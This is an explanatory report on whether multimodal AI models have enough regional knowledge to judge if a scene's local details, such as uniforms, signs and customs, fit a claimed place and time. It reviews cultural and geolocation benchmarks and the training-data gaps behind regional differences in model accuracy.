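# Do multimodal models have enough local knowledge to judge whether a scene is plausible?

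## What does it take to judge whether a scene is plausible?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in images, video or sound as well as text and answers in text. Users can ask such a model whether something in a scene looks wrong. The answer depends partly on local details, which are features such as police badges, shop signs and accents that differ between countries and change over the years. A scene has local plausibility if its local details fit the place and time claimed by the person sharing it. Models' ability to judge this is most doubtful for the Global South, a loose term for most of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, because the pictures used to train them come mostly from elsewhere.

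A case from the Philippines shows what the judgement involves. On March 7, 2026, a Facebook page posted a 26-second clip of a man in police uniform shouting in Filipino at fast-food staff and slamming trays on the counter, which drew 1.9 million views. The national police's anti-cybercrime group found that the clip was AI-generated, according to Manila Bulletin's *PNP warns public vs AI-generated deceptive content vs cops* (2026). VERA Files' *Clip of police officer losing temper at fast food counter AI-GENERATED* (2026), a Philippine fact-check, lists the visual evidence. The man's shoulder patch differed from the genuine one, and other details of his dress matched no authorised police uniform. The menu board had no readable text. People in the background vanished, and so did a drink cup when the man lifted the tray.

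VERA Files also asked an Indian group, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, to run the clip through AI-media detectors, tools trained to detect whether AI made or altered a file. The results conflicted. Three detectors rated the video as probably AI-made, another classified one frame as AI-made and a second as human-made, and four audio detectors found no AI in the sound. The unit suspected that the text box and emoji pasted over the footage had interfered with some of the detectors.

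Of these clues, only the uniform requires local knowledge. A viewer in Oslo can see a cup disappear, but has to know what Philippine police wear to see that the patch is wrong.

### The steps of the judgement

Checking the patch takes six steps, and each can fail while the others succeed.

1. See the detail. The patch fills a small part of the frame, and the text box hid most of the officer's body. A model can hold perfect knowledge of police insignia and still miss a badge it cannot make out.
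2. Establish the claimed place and date. Filipino speech and a Filipino caption point to the Philippines, but a silent repost with a new caption could claim another country. Dates matter too: a checker who takes an old clip for a new one will compare it with the wrong dress code.
3. Recall what is normal there. A model may describe the patch accurately and have nothing to set against it, or may fall back on the police of some better-documented country.
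4. Compare the two. A model might describe both the patch in the clip and the genuine patch correctly when someone asks about each, yet never put them side by side when the question is just "does this look right?"
5. Decide how much the mismatch matters. A costume or an outdated uniform would also produce a wrong patch, so the mismatch is a reason to look further before it is a verdict.
6. Abstain when the norm is unknown. The failure here is a confident guess.

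Few studies test all six together, so a good score on one of them leaves the whole judgement open.

It is well documented that models guess when they lack visual evidence. For *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) built 1,404 matched pairs of physics videos. In each pair, a single change to one video makes the outcome impossible to determine from what it shows, so the right response is to decline to answer. They scored 16 models on both answering when the evidence sufficed and abstaining when it did not, and the best reached only 0.292. Yet simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity could separate answerable from unanswerable clips with a score of up to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the models had a usable internal signal that their responses mostly did not reflect. This may not hold for missing local knowledge, because a model that has never encountered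 a Philippine police patch may have no such signal.

### Four neighbouring questions

Local plausibility is easy to confuse with physical plausibility, the search for traces of AI, geolocation, and checks on where a file came from, but each of these can lead to a different conclusion about the same picture.

Judging whether a scene is plausible can take local knowledge as well as an understanding of physics, because a uniform that is right in Manila may be wrong in Oslo, even though shadows follow the same rules in both. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) sorts the visible flaws of AI-generated pictures into five kinds: anatomy, style, function (a guitar with slack strings, garbled text), physics, and sociocultural implausibility. The last is somewhat broader than local implausibility, since it includes bathing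 suits at a funeral, but it also covers the paper's example of Ukrainian servicemen in the wrong shirts and hats. Among the 218 generated images that people found hardest to identify, the researchers marked physics violations in 20 and sociocultural ones in 12. The sociocultural count may be too low, because annotators can only mark the cultural mistakes they recognise.

Traces of AI don't show that an event was invented, because AI can also alter a picture of something that happened. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes a widely shared photograph of a US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti local. The pilot seems to have four fingers on each hand, and the file contains an invisible Google AI watermark. The event still appears genuine. A video shows the same scene, satellite imagery confirms the location, and AFP found an earlier, blurry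 version that seems to be the original. Detectors can also miss fabricated pictures. In GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, two staff members of the human-rights group WITNESS describe tests from February 2024. A detector recognised a fabricated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, but classified it as real after the testers cropped and rescaled it. Detectors have changed since then, but the disagreement over the police clip suggests that the problem remains.

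Geolocation means using the content of an image or recording to work out where it was made. A plausibility check instead starts with a claimed place and tests whether the details fit. If a geolocation tool answered "Philippines" for the police clip, it would have interpreted the cues correctly, but its answer would not show whether the event took place.

Checks on a file's origin use metadata, watermarks and earlier copies online. They can be decisive when this information survives, but often it does not. Social media platforms may strip metadata on upload, as GIJN notes, and taking a screenshot also removes it.

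This matters because implausible scenes are sometimes real. In late August 2026, a giant digital billboard in Cairo welcomed Xi Jinping in Arabic as president of "the Republic of China", a formal name associated with Taiwan. Omitting "People's" was a diplomatic blunder so unlikely that many people would assume the picture was forged, and some detectors rated it as probably fabricated. Annie Lab's *Cairo billboard to welcome Xi Jinping initially omitted ‘People’s’ from China’s name* (2026) traced the picture to an AFP photographer and found a second video with the same wording on the Facebook account of a Chinese foreign ministry office. By September 1, the display carried the full name. The original wording would therefore be authentic in a picture from August 31 but suspicious in one from September 2, which is why checking the claimed date is one of the steps.

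A real photograph can also look odd because the viewer lacks context. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of blue tape on a Ukrainian soldier's arm, which distinguishes him from Russian troops. The reverse error, taking an AI-generated image for a photograph, is just as common. In the 2025 experiment by Kamali and colleagues, only 32% of answers about the most convincing AI-generated image were right, compared with 28% for the least convincing real photograph.

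### How a picture becomes an answer

A vision-language model is a multimodal model that handles images and text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes three parts. A visual encoder cuts the image into small square patches, turns each one into a list of numbers, and lets the patches exchange information so that each list also reflects its surroundings. A connecting part passes the results, known as visual tokens, to a language model. The language model then takes the visual tokens together with the user's question and writes its answer one piece of text at a time. If v stands for the visual tokens and t₁, t₂, … for the pieces of text, question included, the model estimates

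p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v),

the probability of the next piece given everything so far, picks one, and repeats.

Small details can suffer before the language model gets involved. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google.<br>

According to that 2026 paper, the encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, divides it into 4,096 patches, and averages neighbouring patches into 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers a square 56 pixels wide. A shoulder badge 40 pixels across falls within one to four tokens, each of which also covers some of the sleeve or background. The encoder averages its summaries of the patches, not raw pixels, so some information about the badge may survive, but its fine design could be lost. Other models compress less. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, accepts images at their original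 resolution and merges only four visual features into each token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

Whatever the model has learned about police uniforms is stored in its weights and affects its answer only by making some words more likely than others. The model doesn't look up uniforms in a register. It can produce a fluent answer even when the visual tokens contain little information about the badge. Researchers use the word "grounding" for basing an answer on what is in the image rather than on what usually goes with it.

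### Why rare details are harder

The weights reflect the training pictures, which are unevenly spread across countries. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (*Where Do Images Come From?*, 2026) traced captions to countries in three large English-language collections, for 20 everyday things such as houses, shops and flags. Among captions that named a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48%, all of Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. These figures are a rough guide to what models are trained on, because more than half of the captions named no place and the makers of many leading models do not publish their training data. The shares also vary a good deal with language, and South America's rose to 26.4% in Spanish captions.

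Even when a country appears often in a dataset, few of its images may show the details needed to judge a scene. In LAION-400M, an older collection, China has more mentions than any other country, but *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found a person in only 23% of those images. Images without people, such as landscapes, can't teach a model what local uniforms look like.

Scarcity lowers accuracy. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) tested models on 290 rarely pictured categories and found scores up to 20 percentage points below those on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Unusual combinations do damage of their own, even when each object is common. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how strongly two things go together in training captions with pointwise mutual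 information,

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

which is high when a and b appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They then pasted small pictures of other objects into ordinary photographs. CLIP, a widely used image encoder, recognised the main object about 10 points less often with the least expected companions than with the most expected ones. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built on CLIP, showed gaps of about 15 points on open-ended questions, and it was readier to answer "yes" when the things in a question usually go together.

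Both models are old, and the experiment measured recognition rather than plausibility. The result is still worrying, because a misplaced local detail is almost by definition an unusual combination. Rarity can help a model spot an error like a penguin in a desert, since a pairing that hardly ever appears in the training data may well be a mistake. It helps much less with a Philippine shoulder patch, because the genuine patch may be nearly as rare in that data as the fake.

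Newer models still have this problem. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that larger models do better on average but still fail on rare, cultural and time-bound knowledge. Search can fill some of these gaps. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) tested models on a news-style task of matching a name in a Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese text, with its picture, to the right Wikipedia article. The previous best model scored 81.1% overall but lost between 15.4 and 39.9 points on the rarest 5% of entries, depending on how the researchers defined rarity. Longer reasoning alone did not significantly improve accuracy on those entries. Reasoning combined with Wikipedia searches did, raising it from 47.6% to 63.9% on the entries with the fewest language editions. A shoulder patch is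 harder to check than a name because the model must notice it, find words to search for it, and find a page that shows a genuine one.

### How researchers score the answers

We can define the usual measures using numbers from an experiment by Kamali and colleagues, in which participants correctly identified 76% of AI-generated images and 74% of real photographs. At those rates, if they saw 100 of each and had to flag the generated ones, they would flag 76 and miss 24, and they would also flag 26 real photographs.

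- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 150 out of 200, or 75%.
- Chance level is the score that guessing would earn: 50% here, 25% on a question with four options.
- Recall is the share of generated images that they catch: 76%.
- Precision is the share of their flags that are right: 76 out of 102, or about 75%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), again about 75%. It is high only when both are high.
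- The false alarm rate is the share of real photographs that they wrongly flag: 26%. More generally, a false alarm is an authentic or ordinary scene that a person or model wrongly flags as odd or fabricated.

Precision depends heavily on how common fakes are. If 100 generated images were mixed with 9,900 real ones, the same participants would still catch 76 of the fakes, but they would also flag 2,574 real photographs, so precision would fall to about 3%. Someone who called every picture real would be 99% accurate without catching any fakes.

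The scores also depend on the task. Flagging the Cairo billboard counts as a hit if the task is to find wrong wording, but as a false alarm if the task is to find fabricated pictures.

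## How much do models know about everyday life outside the West?

Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what models know about local life. A typical question requires the model to identify a dish, garment or festival in a photograph, or the place it comes from.

### How researchers build the tests

Many recent tests build on two from 2024, CVQA and CulturalVQA. In both, people wrote questions about pictures from several parts of the world, and later researchers credit both with exposing gaps in accuracy between regions. Their coverage of some regions was limited. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) counts only five African languages in CVQA, from four countries. The two benchmarks also leave the cause of a wrong answer unclear. A model that can't say where people play the instrument in a photograph may not recognise the instrument,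 or may recognise it but not know where it is played. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither benchmark asks the same question in words alone, which would separate the two failures.

*Afri-MCQA* follows CVQA's guidelines but covers much more of Africa, with about 7,500 question-and-answer pairs in 15 languages from 12 countries. Tonja and colleagues hired native speakers living in those countries and encouraged them to use their own photographs. The annotators wrote one right and three wrong answers for each question, in English and in their own language, and read them aloud for a spoken version.

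For *JEEM*, Kadaoui, Atwany and colleagues (2025) collected 2,178 images of daily life in Jordan, the Emirates, Egypt and Morocco from Wikimedia, Flickr and their own albums. One native speaker described each image. Another, who saw only the description, wrote five questions in dialect, much as a blind user might question an assistant. This method produces natural questions, but many, such as how many boats are in the picture, need no local knowledge.

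For India, Faraz, Akash and colleagues (2025), in *IndicVisionBench*, combined 615 images from volunteers with 3,502 that cultural experts found online, aiming for about 100 per state or territory. Google's Gemini models drafted six questions per image and people corrected them. Gemini 2.5 Flash later scored best, and having drafted some of the questions may have helped it. (The benchmark also tests the reading of Indian scripts, a separate skill.)

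The main test in *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses generated pictures instead of photographs. Tan and colleagues started from an earlier text benchmark, for which people in 16 regions had described their everyday habits, and kept 313 question templates whose answers a picture could show. An image generator then produced 4,916 pictures. Because a generator may draw stereotypes, they compared generated and real pictures on 100 facts. Three models averaged 74.7% with the generated pictures and 76.3% with the real ones. Annotators rejected only 27 of 500 sampled pictures, but they were research assistants who looked up what they didn't know, so they could have missed mistakes that a local would see at once.

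### What a correct answer proves

*BLEnD-Vis* includes a picture of jelly and asks where this snack is common among preschool children. The correct answer is West Java, and the other options are Greece, North Korea and Assam.

A model that picks it has ranked West Java above three alternatives. It may know what Javanese children eat. It may also have ruled out the other three, or relied on the surroundings, because the instructions to the image generator named the region as well as the snack. In symbols, if x is the picture and r a region, the model picks the option with the highest p(r | x), and by Bayes' rule

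p(r | x) ∝ p(x | r) p(r).

A picture can fit West Java better than Greece and still contain something nobody in West Java would ever see, so a plausibility check needs to determine whether p(x | r) is unusually low for the one region the caption claims.

Multiple-choice questions also give hints. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) put the same 59 questions about the Igbo, a Nigerian people, to models in both formats, using only text. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time, but only 26.0% of its explanations were fully correct. GPT-4o mini fell from 87.0% to 2.3%. Part of the drop comes from the marking, because a fully correct explanation is a much stricter standard than a correct choice. Still, Tonja and colleagues found large drops with pictures too, even in English and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model they tested.

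The wording of some questions gives away part of the answer. When Faraz and colleagues withheld the images, Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 4.14 out of 10 on short answers in English, compared with 8.22 with the images.

### Scores by region and language

*BLEnD-Vis* tests each fact with three questions. The first names the region and asks for the item ("what is a common snack in West Java?"). The second names the item and asks for the region. The third replaces the item's name with a picture. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of 12 models for 11 of the 16 regions. Random guessing would score 25%.

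| Region | Text, asks for item | Text, asks for region | Picture, asks for region |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| United Kingdom | 66.0 | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| China | 61.9 | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| Mexico | 59.1 | 55.0 | 77.1 |
| Indonesia | 52.8 | 59.0 | 73.5 |
| Northern Nigeria | 44.4 | 48.3 | 67.1 |
| West Java | 44.2 | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Ethiopia | 43.8 | 37.5 | 64.7 |
| Assam | 46.6 | 38.0 | 57.1 |
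| Algeria | 50.7 | 36.8 | 53.3 |
| North Korea | 49.5 | 35.5 | 55.5 |

Models score about as well on China as on the United States and Britain, so the divide isn't simply between the West and everyone else. The gap between the best and worst regions is 22 points when the question asks for an item, 42 when a text question asks for a region, and 29 when the region question comes with a picture. Tan and colleagues suspect that models default to well-known countries when they are unsure. This would raise the American score and lower the Algerian one even if the model had equally little knowledge of both, so the first column is the fairer measure of knowledge.

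These averages include several small, weak models. GPT-4o, the best of the 12, answered 92.0% of the picture questions correctly. But it answered both the text and picture versions of a question about a region correctly only 60.8% of the time, so whether it got a fact right often depended on how the question presented it.

In India, models were weakest on content from the Odia-speaking east, where even Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled in every language. Faraz and colleagues found that English questions generally worked best whatever the region, followed by Hindi and Bengali. They found no consistent benefit from asking in the local language, such as using Tamil for a picture from Tamil Nadu.

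Results from the Arab world raise doubts about using AI models as graders. Kadaoui and colleagues had native speakers rate how well captions matched pictures, from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4o's captions scored 4.84 for Jordan, 4.64 for Morocco and 4.44 for Egypt, close to the scores for captions written by people. For the Emirates, they scored only 3.24, against 4.48 for those written by people. When GPT-4 did the rating instead, it scored the Emirati captions higher than the Egyptian and Moroccan ones. The sample was small, with 50 images per country and one human rater per caption. But if an AI grader can overlook local mistakes, the open-answer scores in *IndicVisionBench*, which GPT-4o graded, may also be too high.

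### Have newer models closed the gap?

The best models already answer nearly all easy questions about familiar things correctly, but tests from 2026 suggest that the regional gap persists on harder questions.

The clearest evidence comes from text. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates of everyday norms in 90 societies with the actual norms there. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation was 0.91 in the West, 0.90 in Latin America, 0.86 in Asia and 0.79 in Africa, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was 0.86 in the West and 0.76 in Africa. Both models' estimates matched African norms fairly closely, but less closely than Western ones.

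Regional differences are less consistent in tests with images. *ValueGround* (2026) asked six models to match a country's values to pictures, and they averaged 68.8% for the United States and 58.1% for Mexico, the hardest country. *Polytropos* (2026) tested whether models could identify the culture a museum object came from, and found accuracy of 80% for East Asia, 55% for Europe and 25% for the Americas. Museum objects are a poor guide to everyday things such as work clothes, but this result is a reason not to assume that models always know Europe best.

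*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models can judge a scene. It contains 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, and the images in each pair differ in one culturally relevant detail. One pair shows a ceramic plate given as a present in Japan. The gift is harmless with three fish on the plate but offensive with four, because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". The model receives each image separately, along with the name of the country, and labels the behaviour as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if both labels are right. Random guessing would score 11%, and the best of 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 25.3%. Accuracy was lowest for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia, and higher for Western Europe, Argentina and Brazil.

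Models also still struggle with rare objects. When Nikandrou and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on naming 1,090 culture-specific things from pictures, such as regional dishes and traditional instruments, it scored only 44.6%. Such mistakes can be dangerous. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) showed three leading models a picture of camphor cubes, which are poisonous, with a question in Tamil asking whether the user could eat them. All three models mistook the cubes for sugar.

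The gap therefore seems to have moved towards rarer items and harder questions. We can't tell from these studies how much it has narrowed overall, because they use different tests and stronger models have appeared since. *NormViz* allows one comparison between generations, in which GPT-4o scored 16.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 22.7%. That is progress, but the average can rise without scores for the weakest regions catching up.

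### Why the gaps exist

The usual explanation for regional gaps in models' knowledge is unequal training data. Tan and colleagues explain their regional scores this way. Their explanation is consistent with how often image captions name different countries, which is rarely for those in Africa and often for China, but this match doesn't show that unequal data causes the differences in scores.

Yerukola and colleagues provide better evidence, because they changed the training data and measured the effect. They generated about 64,000 images of social customs, excluding the customs used in their test, and trained two small models on the images with written explanations. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL 4B, improved from 14.9% to 27.7%, although its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. It gained 15 to 25 points in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but only 8 to 11 in Europe, as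 we'd expect if missing data had hurt performance most in the first three regions. But those regions also started lower and had more room to improve, which weakens the inference. The inference is also weaker because the training taught the model how to use the three labels. The model improved far more on "neutral" than on "meaningful", which was already its strongest label.

A second explanation is that most captions are in English, written by people who don't mention what a local would. Kadaoui and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Arabic speakers wrote new captions for 500 images from a standard English-captioned collection and often mentioned details the English captions had left out. This is suggestive, but a proper test would train two otherwise identical models on captions in different languages.

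Tonja and colleagues found that openly available models did worse when questioned in African languages than in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well in both, so its remaining errors are hard to blame on the language of the question.

Local photographs are also scarce. Yerukola and colleagues searched a large web collection, country by country, for real pictures of the customs in their test, but only 7.2% of the final pairs came from that search. A shortage of pictures would also explain a result from Nikandrou and colleagues. When GPT-5.2 was given only an object's name, it described the object correctly 90.5% of the time, about twice its score for naming the same objects from pictures. Its training text evidently covered many things that it couldn't recognise.

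The comparison isn't quite fair, because recognition requires the exact name, while a short description can be vague and the name it starts from often contains a hint. But the gap doesn't close as models grow. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 21 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter version on description, but less than 2 points higher on recognition.

More photographs might not be enough to fix this. When Nikandrou and colleagues edited models to name an object correctly, the models still scored only 7 to 28% on related questions, such as where people use it. The edits added a label without connecting it to information the models already had. Some of the missing information also isn't visual. When Tan and colleagues trained four models only on text questions, the models' scores on picture questions about new facts rose by an average of 16 points. One model gained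 40 points, perhaps only because it had learned the format, while the other three gained about 8.

Unequal data is thus the best-supported explanation, but it covers two problems. A local fact may be missing from a model's training data, or the model may have learned the fact from text but fail to connect it to the picture. Searching with the picture can sometimes help the model make that connection. In an example from *M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025), a model mistook a plate of Indian lemon rice for biryani and named it correctly only after a search that used both the picture and the text. Across the paper's tests, which included CVQA, adding search results helped some models and made others worse.

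### Does a country have one culture?

A single score for "India" or "Indonesia" covers a huge and varied population and can hide large differences within it. *BLEnD-Vis* scores West Java, a province of Indonesia, separately. Averaged over the three formats, models reached 61.8% for Indonesia and 49.2% for West Java. People who share a language don't necessarily share cultural knowledge either. Kadaoui and colleagues showed a picture of Omani halwa, a Gulf dessert, to annotators from the four Arabic-speaking countries in their study. Only the Emirati recognised it. The Jordanian took it for a similar Levantine sweet, and the Egyptian and the Moroccan described a chocolate dessert.

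Yerukola and colleagues accept that customs vary within a country, but consider countries a practical place to start because their people share a history and much of their experience. Faraz and colleagues use Indian states instead, and Kadaoui and colleagues chose countries to represent four dialect regions. Smaller units help, but customs also vary within a state of 100 million people. The problem is well known in the field. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on culture and language technology, found that researchers call for both wider coverage and more accurate models of cultural complexity.

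Yerukola and colleagues also kept an image pair only if at least two of its three annotators from the country agreed on the labels. This keeps one person's view from being treated as a national custom. It also excludes customs that people in a country disagree about, so the test doesn't measure how models handle them.

How much the objection matters for plausibility checks depends on the detail being checked. Banknotes usually follow national borders, so a country label suits them, but food, dress and domestic customs often don't follow those borders. A model that has learned one typical version of these customs per country could wrongly flag an authentic picture of a minority community as implausible.

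### From naming things to judging scenes

Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can name a typical example of something or say where it comes from. Nikandrou and colleagues, for example, filtered their pictures so that each was representative of its category. Judging a scene, however, requires knowing how much an object can vary before it is wrong for the setting. Kadaoui and colleagues mention the *kandura*, a long white robe worn by men in the Gulf, which differs only subtly from the *djellaba* worn in Upper Egypt. A model that calls both "traditional Arab dress" is accurate, but it would miss that a *kandura* is out of place in a scene supposedly filmed in an Egyptian village.

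Wrong names can cause the opposite error. GPT-4o mistook the Omani halwa for the Levantine sweet, as the Jordanian annotator had. If it had been checking a real photograph of an Emirati family's table, that mistake would have given it a reason to doubt the location.

*NormViz* comes closer to testing whether models can judge plausibility, because one of its labels marks behaviour that is inappropriate for the place. Most models were weak on this label. GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 58.8 out of 100 on culturally meaningful behaviour but only 17.9 on inappropriate behaviour, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.8 and 53.8. Misreading the images explains only part of this weakness. When Yerukola and colleagues replaced each image with a written description of its intended content, GPT-5.2's score on pairs doubled, but only to 45.3%. However, *NormViz* tests knowledge of social customs, and a model may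 be better or worse at judging objects.

The benchmarks may in some ways understate how much a model could help a fact-checker, who usually has a claimed location to give it. Tonja and colleagues found that models answered better when the prompt named the country.

But a claimed location can also mislead a model. *IndicVisionBench* includes questions that contain a false assumption, which the model should reject. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.30 out of 10 on ordinary long-answer questions in English but 5.79 on these, and GPT-4o dropped from 8.75 to 2.95. In Telugu, Gemini scored 2.73 on the false-assumption questions. These questions did not ask the model to look for errors, as "does anything here look wrong for Manila?" does. If a user instead asks "what are these Manila police officers doing?", the model may describe the scene without questioning whether the officers are from Manila.

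## Can models tell where a scene is set?

A real photograph can have a false caption. If someone posts a photograph of Indonesian police and says it shows Manila, the badges will be wrong for the Philippines, and a model that trusts the caption could conclude that the scene is fabricated. A checker therefore has to test the claimed location against other evidence before using it to judge the details. If the uniform is the only reason to think a picture was taken in Manila, the fact that it suits Manila doesn't show that the scene is plausible.

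### How a model locates a picture

A world champion of GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate Street View images, told Georgia Tech that he starts with roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country. Once he knows the country, he looks at vegetation, landscape and architecture. Vision-language models write out similar reasoning. They list landmarks, the script on signs, plants, road markings and building styles, propose a country, and then narrow it down to a city or street. A model with web search can also look up a shop name or a building and revise its guess.

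Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, looked for location inside the models instead of in their answers. They recorded the numbers A that a model computes at one of its layers for thousands of photographs, and fitted the simplest possible formula for turning those numbers into the true coordinates Y. The fit chooses the weights W that minimise

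‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the second term discourages extreme weights. If such a simple formula recovers the coordinates, the model has already encoded them. For landmarks and streets it explained up to about 80% of the variation in coordinates, but food and close-ups of objects gave away very little. Models trained on text as well as images did much better than most models trained on images alone, and only they got much from pictures of signs.

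In some models, the information faded in the later layers unless the prompt asked about location. Asking only "does anything look wrong?" may therefore draw on less of the model's local knowledge than first asking where the picture comes from, although the experiment did not include plausibility questions.

### How accurate are the guesses?

In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on EarthWhere, a benchmark of 810 images in two parts. In the first part, the model sees 500 street panoramas and picks the country of each from four options. The wrong options are mostly neighbours of the right one, and the researchers removed easy pictures, such as those with national flags. The second part has 310 images from YouTube and Bilibili, a Chinese video site, where people had filmed themselves working out a picture's location step by step. The model must give coordinates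 or an address, often down to the street. An address earns credit for each correct level from the country downwards, stopping at the first mistake. For example, if a hint gives the country, and the model gets the province and city right but the county wrong, it scores two levels out of five, or 0.4.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average accuracy, at 56.32%, and the best open model, GLM-4.5V, reached 34.71%. On the country questions alone, Gemini scored 68.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

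Web search lowered accuracy on the country questions by 1.7% on average and by 13.2% for GPT-4o. More reasoning barely changed the results. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the pictures, which often contain nothing specific enough to search for. In one case GPT-4o answered correctly based on the trees and fencing, but overlooked both when it had web access. Search raised scores on the second part, whose images contain more detail, by about 6.5% in relative terms. Moderate reasoning effort also gave better results than low effort there, but high effort brought no further gain.

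Volunteers had checked 861 visual clues in the second part, so Qian and colleagues could also measure whether a model's written reasoning used the right ones. They weighted each clue by how much it improves the achievable answer, averaged over every order in which the clues could be added. The resulting score correlated only weakly with the quality of the answer, between 0.12 and 0.39 depending on the model. GPT-5 had the lowest figures, but it shows only a summary of its reasoning. A model can evidently list the right clues and still put the picture in the wrong place, so a convincing explanation is little reason to trust the location.

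Models identify the right city much less often than the right country. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) let models turn and walk through Street View for up to eight steps at 1,200 locations in 100 cities. GPT-5 Mini named the right country 81.2% of the time and the right city 34.5%. Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right country less often (69.8%) but the right city more often (50.1%). Six volunteers with some GeoGuessr experience did far worse than both models, at 36.6% for countries and 7.1% for cities. Walking around mostly helped models whose first guess was already close, and models rarely recovered from a bad first guess.

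### Accuracy by region

EarthWhere shows that models locate YouTube videos, which mostly show Europe and America, far more accurately than Bilibili videos, which mostly show China. Without web search, models averaged 61.2% on address questions from YouTube and 18.5% on those from Bilibili. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within a kilometre of the right spot for 65.6% of the YouTube pictures for which it had to give coordinates and 6.4% of the Bilibili ones.

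Qian and colleagues attribute the gap to regional bias, but I doubt that bias explains all of it. The figure also compares the West with a single country, so it may not represent the Global South as a whole.

The two sets come from different video makers, and the Bilibili puzzles may be harder. In Tan and colleagues' test of everyday habits, models also did about as well on China as on the United States, which suggests that a lack of knowledge about China is not the whole explanation.

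Locatelli and colleagues give results for every inhabited continent. The table shows the median distance in kilometres between a landmark's true location and the location recovered from inside the model.

| Continent | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 753 | 960 | 799 |
| Asia | 1,546 | 1,689 | 1,755 |
| North America | 1,768 | 1,891 | 1,785 |
| Africa | 1,866 | 2,247 | 2,486 |
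| South America | 3,965 | 4,225 | 5,033 |
| Oceania | 7,259 | 9,720 | 7,140 |

The recovered coordinates were far more accurate for Europe than for other regions. But the formula that recovers them was fitted to the same collection of landmarks, about two-thirds of which are European, so part of Europe's advantage may come from the formula rather than the models. For Africa and South America, the recovered locations were usually in the right broad part of the world.

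The Street View experiment avoids this problem because it scores the models' own guesses. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave six models four fixed views of each location, all six made larger errors in developing countries. The difference in average error ranged from 452 to 1,936 km, though for Gemini 3.0 Flash it was within the margin of error. The gap was less consistent when the models could move around, and one model, Llama 4 Scout, did better in developing countries. Averaged over the models, 67% of guesses for Mozambique and 54% for Thailand named the wrong country. Models often accurately described a Southeast Asian street's tropical plants, weathered infrastructure and motorcycles, but those features fit half a dozen countries. They mistook Thai locations for Vietnamese ones 23% of the time.

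### Landmarks and people as shortcuts

A single striking feature can outweigh everything else in a picture. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, give the example of a tower in Las Vegas that resembles the Eiffel Tower. To measure the pull of such a landmark, they compare a model's probabilities for the full picture x with those for x′, the same picture with the landmark masked. If t is the true place and r is the place that the landmark on its own suggests, the harm is

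log [P(t | x′) / P(r | x′)] − log [P(t | x) / P(r | x)].

Suppose a model rates Las Vegas four times as likely as Paris when the tower is hidden, and Paris four times as likely as Las Vegas when it is visible. The harm is then log 4 − log ¼, or about 2.8. A value of zero would mean the landmark made no difference to the comparison.

Zhou and colleagues collected 3,000 photographs whose landmarks had misled a model. GPT-4o came within 25 km of the correct location for 30.5% of them and within 750 km for 67.8%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a much smaller model, did so for 16.8% and 44.6%. Because the researchers selected the photographs this way, these scores don't measure how often landmarks mislead models in ordinary use. After the researchers trained the smaller model by rewarding it for using several clues instead of one, its score within 25 km rose to 27.3%.

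People in the picture can have the same effect. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to insert a person into 329 photographs with known locations, 47 from each of seven parts of the world. They made 28 versions of each photograph, all with the same correct location, covering seven racial categories, men and women, and clothing that was either unspecified or stereotypically associated with the category.

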